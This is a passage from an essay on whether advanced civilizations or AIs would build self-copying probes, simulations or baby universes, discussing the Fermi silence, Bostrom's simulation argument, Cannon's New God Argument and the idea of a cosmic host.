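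The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that a prudent civilization would not build such machines. With enough material, the descendants of a one-ton probe would outweigh all the stars in the Galaxy after fewer than 130 doublings. The makers could not be sure of staying in control of the probes, which could also use the makers' home as material. Sagan and Newman thought that advanced civilizations would also have reason to destroy any probes that others built.

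Like Salib's argument about AIs that decline to improve themselves, this is a good reason for one civilization to hold back. But it takes only one exception to fill the Galaxy. If there have been N civilizations, and each independently had a probability q of launching probes, the chance that none did is

(1 − q)^N

If ten civilizations are each independently 99% likely to hold back, the chance that all of them do is about 90%. For a thousand civilizations, it is less than one in 20,000. If civilizations are common, prudence can explain why we have seen no sign of them only if it is almost universal or somebody enforces it.

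The same formula limits what we can learn from the silence. When q is small, the result depends almost entirely on N × q, the expected number of civilizations that launch probes. If this number were much above three, the chance of seeing no probes would be below 5%, and silence would be surprising. But a low number could mean either that many civilizations have existed and hardly any expand, or that hardly any have existed and nearly all would expand. The convergence hypothesis could be true in the second case.

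In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg made the puzzle harder by estimating how little energy expansion could take. They describe a civilization that takes apart the planet Mercury to surround the Sun with solar collectors. About six hours of the Sun's output would then be enough to launch probes toward every galaxy within reach. They estimate that probes could reach over 100 million galaxies at half the speed of light, and about four billion at 99% of it. By the same reasoning, probes from millions of other galaxies could have reached us by now, so N should include civilizations far outside our Galaxy.

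If expansion took so few resources, a single faction might be able to do it, and to prevent it a civilization would need to restrain all its members as well as its government. But nobody has yet built a machine that can mine rock and turn it into a copy of itself, let alone one that still works after millions of years in space. If either problem is much harder than Armstrong and Sandberg assumed, that would be enough to explain why we see no signs of other civilizations.

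In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson argued that when a civilization expands, selection would fill its frontier with the colonists who moved on fastest, whatever the founders had wanted. Suppose that the stars are ten light-years apart and probes take 100 years to travel between them. One group of colonists spends 1,000 years building up each new home before launching more probes, and another spends 100. After a million years, the first group has spread about 9,000 light-years and the second 50,000. Only the hasty group would be at the frontier, even if nearly everybody back home preferred to settle down. The argument requires colonists to differ in haste and to pass that difference on, so probes that copied a patient founder faithfully enough would stay patient.

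In 2021, Hanson and three colleagues proposed how expanding civilizations could be common yet unseen. They estimated that "loud" civilizations, which expand quickly and visibly change the regions they occupy, may already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume. We wouldn't see most of them, because they would arrive soon after the light that showed they were coming. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, suppose that one started a billion light-years away and spread at 90% of the speed of light. Light from its start would take a billion years to reach us and its probes about 1.11 billion, so we would have only about 110 million years to notice it. If it spread at half the speed of light, we would have a billion years.

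Our empty neighborhood may also reflect a selection effect. If expanding civilizations prevent new ones from arising in their territory, any young civilization will find itself in a region that nobody has taken yet. We should then expect our neighborhood to look empty even if much of the universe is occupied. The estimate of 40% to 50% depends on assumptions about how hard it is for intelligent life to evolve and how visible these civilizations would be, so it shows only that seeing no civilizations nearby is compatible with expansion elsewhere.

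Civilizations may also be rare, destroy themselves early, or send out probes too small for us to have noticed. Each explanation implies something different about how many agents exist and what they want, and we can't tell which is right just from the fact that we haven't detected any. If a self-copying probe arrived, we would know that at least one civilization had launched it or failed to stop someone from doing so. We still wouldn't know whether most civilizations would choose to launch one, because we wouldn't have observed those that chose not to.

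## Would advanced intelligences create other creators?

A self-copying probe makes more machines to carry on its maker's work. An advanced civilization might also make a simulated world, or even a new universe, whose inhabitants have goals of their own and may make worlds themselves. If many civilizations did this, somebody may have made our world.

### The simulation argument

In 2003, Nick Bostrom argued that at least one of three claims is true: nearly all civilizations at our level die out before they can simulate people like their ancestors in full detail, nearly all civilizations that gain this ability choose not to use it, or nearly everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

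Let s be the share of civilizations that survive long enough to run such simulations, c the share of those that do run them, and N the average number of histories that each of these simulates. For every real history like ours there are then s × c × N simulated ones. If each history contains about the same number of people, the share of people like us who live in simulations is

scN / (scN + 1)

Suppose that 10% of civilizations survive and that each interested one simulates a million histories.

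| Share of surviving civilizations that run simulations | Share of people like us who are simulated |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% |

The argument assumes that a computer can run a conscious mind, and that people who can't tell which group they belong to should judge the odds by the size of each group. Bostrom didn't know which of the three claims was true, so he did not conclude that we are simulated.

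The answer depends on what advanced civilizations want. Bostrom estimated that a planet-sized computer could simulate the entire mental history of humankind by using less than a millionth of its processing power for one second. If he is right, even a few civilizations that wanted to run simulations could produce most of the people who ever live.

Bostrom saw that the second claim would therefore also require convergence, since nearly every advanced civilization, and nearly every member with the means, would have to lose interest in simulating their ancestors or obey a ban on it. He suggested that they might all come to think it wrong to inflict so much suffering, learn nothing useful from the simulations, or find more efficient ways to enjoy themselves.

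### The New God Argument

Lincoln Cannon, a co-founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, uses a broader version of this reasoning to argue for faith in God. His *New God Argument Version 4.0* (2026) begins with the Courage Assumption, that our civilization probably will not become extinct before it evolves into a superhuman one. His Creation Argument then offers three possibilities: we will probably become extinct before then, we will probably not create many worlds that emulate our evolutionary history, or a superhuman civilization probably created our world. He calls the second possibility the Abstinence Hypothesis.

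The Courage Assumption rules out the first possibility. Cannon rules out the second with the Fecundity Assumption, that as a superhuman civilization we "probably will create many worlds that emulate our evolutionary history". That leaves only the third. He argues separately, based on his case for decentralizing power, that superhuman civilizations would be more compassionate than we are. He thinks compassionate creators may qualify as God.

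*God the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation* (Cannon, 2024) extends the argument beyond simulations to worlds made by any method, including engineered universes.

In *Lincoln Cannon's Transhumanist Argument for Faith in God*, the philosopher Marek Wójtowicz (2025) makes a logical criticism of the word "probably" in a 2022 version of the argument. He cites a survey in which most people took the word to mean 75% to 80%, but some answers were as low as 45%. If "probably" can mean 45%, the claims that a civilization would probably create worlds and that it probably would not could both be true. The deduction therefore works only if "probably" means more than 50%. Cannon (2025), in *Marek Wójtowicz on the New God Argument*, accepts this but doesn't consider it a problem.

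Fixing the meaning at more than 50% leaves another difficulty. The 2022 version assumed that humanity will survive, while version 4.0 assumes only that it probably will. Suppose there is a 60% chance that civilizations like ours survive, and a 60% chance that those that survive create many worlds. Both of Cannon's assumptions then hold, but the chance that such civilizations both survive and create many worlds is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. If they don't do both, there may be no created worlds for us to live in, so it need not be probable that our world has a creator.

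This calculation treats all civilizations as sharing one fate, perhaps because the same technology either destroys them all or spares them all. If instead 60% of civilizations survive and 60% of the survivors create a million worlds each, nearly everybody lives in a made world, as in the first row of the table. So the argument needs claims about what proportion of civilizations survive and create worlds. Cannon's assumptions are about what we will do, so he also has to assume that we are fairly typical.

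Wójtowicz also thinks that Cannon supports the Fecundity Assumption with little more than "tentative futuristic visions". He sees a contradiction between the claims that superhumanity comes from humanity and that humanity comes from superhumanity. He considers the whole argument circular because it assumes that superhumanity will exist and then concludes that we should believe in it.

Cannon answers the second criticism by pointing out that different instances of superhumanity can exist before and after us, just as people can be both ancestors and descendants. This is a good reply, and it also largely answers the charge of circularity, because assuming that we will have superhuman descendants is not the same as assuming that we had a superhuman maker. But it adds no evidence for fecundity. Cannon agrees that he should explain the idea of repeated creation more fully and connect his assumptions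 to the scientific and philosophical literature.

He argues partly that we have practical and moral reasons to trust these assumptions. Trusting them might help us survive, but nothing we decide can change whether somebody made our world. Deciding to create worlds would at most be some evidence that civilizations like ours tend to do so.

### Do agents need worlds to make predictions?

The convergence hypothesis might supply the missing support. Almost any agent can achieve more if it predicts well. One way to predict what a world will do is to simulate it, so agents with enough computing power might create many simulated worlds, whatever their final goals.

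The first step is sound, but most predictions don't require simulating a whole world. To predict whether it will rain next month, the forest agent can leave people's thoughts out of its simulation. Engineers test bridges on models that contain no drivers. An agent that simulated every mind on Earth to predict the price of steel would use an enormous amount of computing power on details that hardly affect the answer.

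Prediction is a better reason to simulate people when the agent wants to predict what people will do. Suppose the paperclip agent expects to meet alien civilizations and wants to know what fraction of them will have built a dangerous AI. It might simulate many histories like ours and count how many produce one. If the true fraction is about half, the typical error in its estimate is √(0.25/n) for n histories, or 5 percentage points for 100 histories and half a point for 10,000. Reducing the error by another factor of ten would take a million histories. The agent would soon have better uses for its computers, but even 10,000 histories from each of a few agents could make simulated people the majority.

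Nobody knows how detailed these simulations would have to be. An insurance company predicts how many of its customers will die next year without modeling their thoughts. But to predict what an inventor will invent, the agent might have to work through the inventor's reasoning step by step, and at some level of detail the model may itself be a mind. An agent that cared only about accuracy would have no reason to seek or avoid creating such a mind.

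The agent would have a reason to stop the simulated people from becoming creators, because any world they simulated would run on the agent's computer and use up its computing power. Once the agent knew whether they had built a dangerous AI, it could switch the simulation off. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, considers a similar case, in which a simulation runs only until its inhabitants build a superintelligence. The need to predict therefore gives the agent some reason to make minds, but very little reason to make minds that will create worlds themselves.

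Simulations that end early are also a problem for the New God Argument. Suppose one civilization becomes superhuman and simulates a million histories like its own, but stops each one before its people become superhuman. Of the 1,000,001 histories, only one has a superhuman future. People who concluded they were probably in a simulation should also conclude that they will probably not become superhuman, which contradicts the Courage Assumption they started with. To avoid this, Cannon needs makers who let their worlds continue, but a maker who only wants predictions usually has no reason to do so.

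### A universe that gives nothing back

Some physicists have asked whether a civilization could create a real universe. *From Black Holes to Baby Universes* (Ansoldi, Merali and Guendelman, 2018) describes how this might happen. Empty space can have more than one stable state, and a region in a higher-energy state, called a false vacuum, can change to a lower one by a quantum process called tunneling. In some cases the region would expand into new space instead of into ours. At first the two universes would be connected by a wormhole, a passage through space that would look like a tiny black hole from our side. As the baby universe grew, the wormhole would pinch shut and cut it off from ours.

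One early estimate is that the starting region would need a mass of only about ten kilograms, within a radius of about 10⁻²⁴ centimeters. Nobody has found a suitable seed, such as a magnetic monopole (a hypothetical particle with a single magnetic pole), and future particle accelerators may not reach the energy required. *On Constructing Baby Universes and Black Holes* (2007) concludes that baby universes "cannot be shown to form in the laboratory", even when quantum effects are included.

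If a civilization did succeed in creating a baby universe, it would gain very little from it. *Creation and Structure of Baby Universes in Monopole Collisions* explains that signals from inside the baby universe could not reach the creator. Energy, trade and military help could not reach it either. The convergent reasons for making probes, guards and workers all depend on what these send back or protect, so none of them applies to a universe cut off from its creator.

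The cosmologist Edward Harrison suggested three other motives, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Phenomena, Comment & Notes*. Makers might want to prove that they know how to create a universe, to build one that is more hospitable to intelligence than their own, or to move into it.

The first motive is partly instrumental, since an experiment can teach its makers some physics. But they could learn this from one or a few uninhabited universes. The second motive is a final desire for intelligent life, or for good places for it to live, so an agent that wanted only paperclips would not have this motive.

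Moving into the new universe is the motive that the convergence hypothesis supports best, because our universe may eventually become unable to support any life. An agent whose goal required it to survive beyond that point would need somewhere else to go. *The Future of Scientific Simulations* (2008) likewise presents a new universe as a way for life to continue indefinitely. But the travelers would have to get through before the wormhole closed, and Ansoldi and colleagues note that keeping one open would take exotic matter with negative energy. The agent would also be looking for an empty universe, since inhabitants with their own goals might compete with it.

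An agent can also have a final goal that covers every universe, including those it will never see. If the paperclip agent valued paperclips wherever they were, it would willingly create a universe full of them, even if it then lost all contact with that universe. It would want some way to pass on its goal, because a universe left to itself might produce paperclips only after billions of years, when some species had a use for them, and that species would probably make many other things too.

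In *God Near or No Mind Hair*, Robin Hanson asks whether the makers of a universe could imprint their memories, personality or values on it. He supposes that a universe has a chance p of developing intelligence, which then makes an average of N similar universes. If p × N is greater than 1, the number of universes tends to grow without limit. With a one in 1,000 chance of intelligence and 10,000 new universes from each one that develops it, each universe produces an average of ten others.

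Hanson thinks we would then be very unlikely to live in the first universe in the line, so ours would probably have had makers. If they could imprint their minds on it, they probably did, and those minds may be hiding somewhere in our universe. If they could not, then even beings who command billions of galaxies cannot reliably imprint their minds on a universe they make.

A third possibility is that the makers could have imprinted themselves but preferred not to. Someone who wanted a world to develop in its own way might make that choice, but the paperclip agent never would, because an independent universe is of hardly any use to it.

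### Universes that reproduce

Universes could reproduce through intelligent life even if few intelligent beings wanted them to. The physicist Lee Smolin proposed in the 1990s that black holes produce new universes with slightly different physical constants. Universes with more black holes would leave more offspring, so most universes would eventually have many black holes. In Harrison's version, intelligent life replaces black holes as the source of new universes. Universes fit for life produce beings who make more universes, while those unfit for life "lack intelligent life and cannot reproduce".

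This could explain why the constants of physics seem so well suited to life. If gravity were somewhat weaker, for example, gas might never have formed stars hot enough to shine. It would also give intelligent beings a kind of motive to create universes. Just as evolution left many animals inclined to care for their young, a long line of universes might lead to laws of physics that tend to produce beings who like making universes, even if those beings don't know or care about the line.

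Gardner (2005), in *The Physical Constants as Biosignature*, develops a similar idea, the Selfish Biocosm hypothesis, in which physical laws and constants work like DNA and highly advanced life copies them into new universes. He objects that Smolin's theory has no mechanism for passing constants on, and that our universe's constants do not seem to be the best ones for making black holes. Michael Price, an evolutionist at Brunel University London, also thinks intelligent life is more likely than black holes to be an adaptation for reproducing universes.

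Gardner counts our universe's friendliness to life as a test his hypothesis has passed, but every explanation that allows for our existence also implies a life-friendly universe. For example, if there are countless universes with random constants, living things will find themselves only in those where life is possible. Gardner objects that nobody can observe those other universes, but the same objection applies to the parent and offspring universes in his own account.

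His claim that the laws of physics should produce intelligence reliably, as an animal's DNA reliably produces an animal, provides a more useful test. If we found that intelligence hardly ever evolves, this would count against his theory, but not against every theory of this kind. In Hanson's terms, a universe can reproduce with a very small p if N is large enough, as a cod does by laying millions of eggs.

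Most of these writers wanted to explain the constants of physics. The futurist John Smart reached a similar picture by starting, as Clément Vidal points out in *The Beginning and the End* (2013), with where civilizations seem to be heading. In a 2021 essay, Smart argues that advanced intelligence moves into ever smaller and denser spaces, rather than out across the stars, until it lives in something like a black hole. There it may meet other civilizations that have done the same, share what it has learned with them, and perhaps make a new universe.

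Smart expects civilizations to converge on this path the way embryos of one species converge on the same adult form. But embryos develop so predictably because they descend from a long line of organisms that developed successfully. We would have to know that our universe had ancestors before we could treat a civilization's history as this kind of development. Smart acknowledges that there is "little science today to prove or disprove" his beliefs about advanced intelligence.

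Vaas (2009), in *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything*, lists simpler explanations than a designer for why the physical constants suit life. Life might be possible under many other conditions, the constants might follow from a deeper theory, or there might be many universes. He considers the last two the most promising, and asks what would have caused a designer. He also treats where our universe came from and what life might do in future as separate questions, so our descendants might make other universes even if nobody made ours.

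Even if we learned that our universe was a baby universe, it wouldn't follow that somebody made it. *Can we live in a baby universe* (2025) describes a theory of particle physics in which such universes form naturally early in the life of a parent universe. For a considerable range of the theory's parameter values, the probability that we live in one is close to 1. In theories of eternal inflation, new universes form naturally and exponentially fast, whereas a civilization takes billions of years to develop. If there were a million natural universes like ours for every one that a civilization made, the chance that somebody made ours would be about one in a million. The simulation argument doesn't have this problem, because simulations don't form naturally.

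### Norms among powerful beings

Agents may also create others because a rule or custom requires it. In a 2024 draft manuscript, Bostrom argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. Its members might be alien civilizations, superintelligent AIs, simulators or gods. He thinks this is likely because such a host could exist in several ways, for instance if the universe is infinite or if we are in a simulation.

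The host might have norms, much as countries have the Geneva Conventions. These could arise because its members come to want the same things as they mature, or because they agree on rules to avoid conflict that would harm them all. Bostrom adds that beings who can never meet might still coordinate by predicting one another's choices and acting on those predictions.

For example, suppose that the forest agent and the paperclip agent live in separate universes, and that each cares about its goal everywhere. The forest agent has some deserts where nothing grows, and the paperclip agent has some wet hills where it can't build factories. The forest agent could make paperclips in its deserts, and the paperclip agent could grow trees on its hills. If each expects the other to do this only if it does the same, both gain by doing so, even though they never communicate. In principle, a maker could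 get something in return this way for creating a universe it will never see. But each agent would have to predict a being it has never observed, including what that being would predict about it.

Bostrom argues that the host may want our civilization to build superintelligence. The host may have no direct access to our region, and humans know little about its norms and can't do much beyond one planet. A superintelligence would be better at working out those norms and acting on them. If it were cooperative, it could also be a useful trading partner.

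So a wide range of hosts might favor creating new powerful agents, but Bostrom suggests that they would care most about how cooperative an agent was. This depends partly on how easily its goals can be satisfied. He thinks people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred, and an agent with the opposite preference would be a worse neighbor. In the extreme case, a superintelligence fully aligned with the host would be more like a loyal delegate than an independent creator, and would shut itself down if it thought the host preferred it not to exist.

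One of Bostrom's examples does describe a reason to leave a new agent independent. Parents hope their child will take over the family farm, and they could legally inject a serum that would guarantee it. They might decide not to because they respect the child's autonomy, while still hoping for that result. Cannon finds a similar idea in Mormon teaching, in which God gives up some control over the world so that people can learn to become gods themselves. A being with these values would have a direct reason to create other creators. But that reason comes from its values, so a paperclip agent could understand it perfectly without being motivated by it.

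We know too little about the norms of a cosmic host to say whether they would require the creation of new worlds, forbid it or ignore it. *What can we say about the cosmic host* argues that the idea of such a host depends on poorly supported assumptions, such as that aliens will want to expand and that advanced minds will think alike. To predict from these norms that powerful beings will create, we first need evidence of what the norms are, and our own wish to exist is weak evidence.

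### Reasons not to make worlds

A world that emulated our evolutionary history would include plagues, famines and slavery, and before those, hundreds of millions of years in which most animals starved or were eaten soon after birth. Some people think the pain in such a world would outweigh the happiness. Even someone who disagreed might hesitate to put millions of people through the Black Death without their consent.

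This creates a tension in the New God Argument. Cannon concludes that superhuman civilizations would be more compassionate than we are, but also assumes that our civilization would create many worlds with histories like its own. A more compassionate civilization should be more reluctant to repeat those histories. The two claims are compatible if such worlds are good on balance, or if their creators can repair the harm they do, but Cannon needs an argument for one of these conditions.

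Simulators could reduce the harm by modeling most creatures too roughly for them to feel anything, or by stopping a simulation that was going badly. Bostrom notes that they might also be able to continue the lives of people who had died in the simulation. Theologians have long debated whether a later life makes up for earlier agony, and more computing power doesn't settle that question.

The makers of a baby universe could do none of this. Once the link closed, they could not find out whether anyone inside was suffering, let alone help. They would have to rely entirely on how they had set it up. They could prepare by simulating many possible universes and creating only the best, as Vidal's proposal of "cosmological artificial selection" suggests. But to find out what life in a universe would be like, they might have to simulate the lives in detail, and so cause some of the suffering they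 hoped to prevent.

They would also be responsible for more than one universe if its inhabitants went on to make others. If each universe led to two more on average, there would be about a thousand in the tenth generation and a million in the twentieth. This raises the stakes without telling the makers whether to go ahead. Suppose they are 60% sure that a typical universe in the line would do 1 unit of good on balance, and think that otherwise it would do 1 unit of harm. Each universe is then worth

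0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2

But if they think harm matters twice as much as an equal amount of good, each universe is worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. A long line of descendants multiplies whichever figure they accept, so a small disagreement about how bad suffering is could lead one civilization to make as many universes as it can and another to make none.

Moral objections to world-making restrain only those who share them. The orthogonality thesis allows for highly intelligent agents with no concern for suffering, and in the simulation table, 99% of people like us are still in simulations even if 999 of every 1,000 surviving civilizations abstain from running them. A civilization that objected strongly enough could ban world-making and monitor its own members, but it could do nothing about makers in other universes or the descendants of any universe it had already released from its control.
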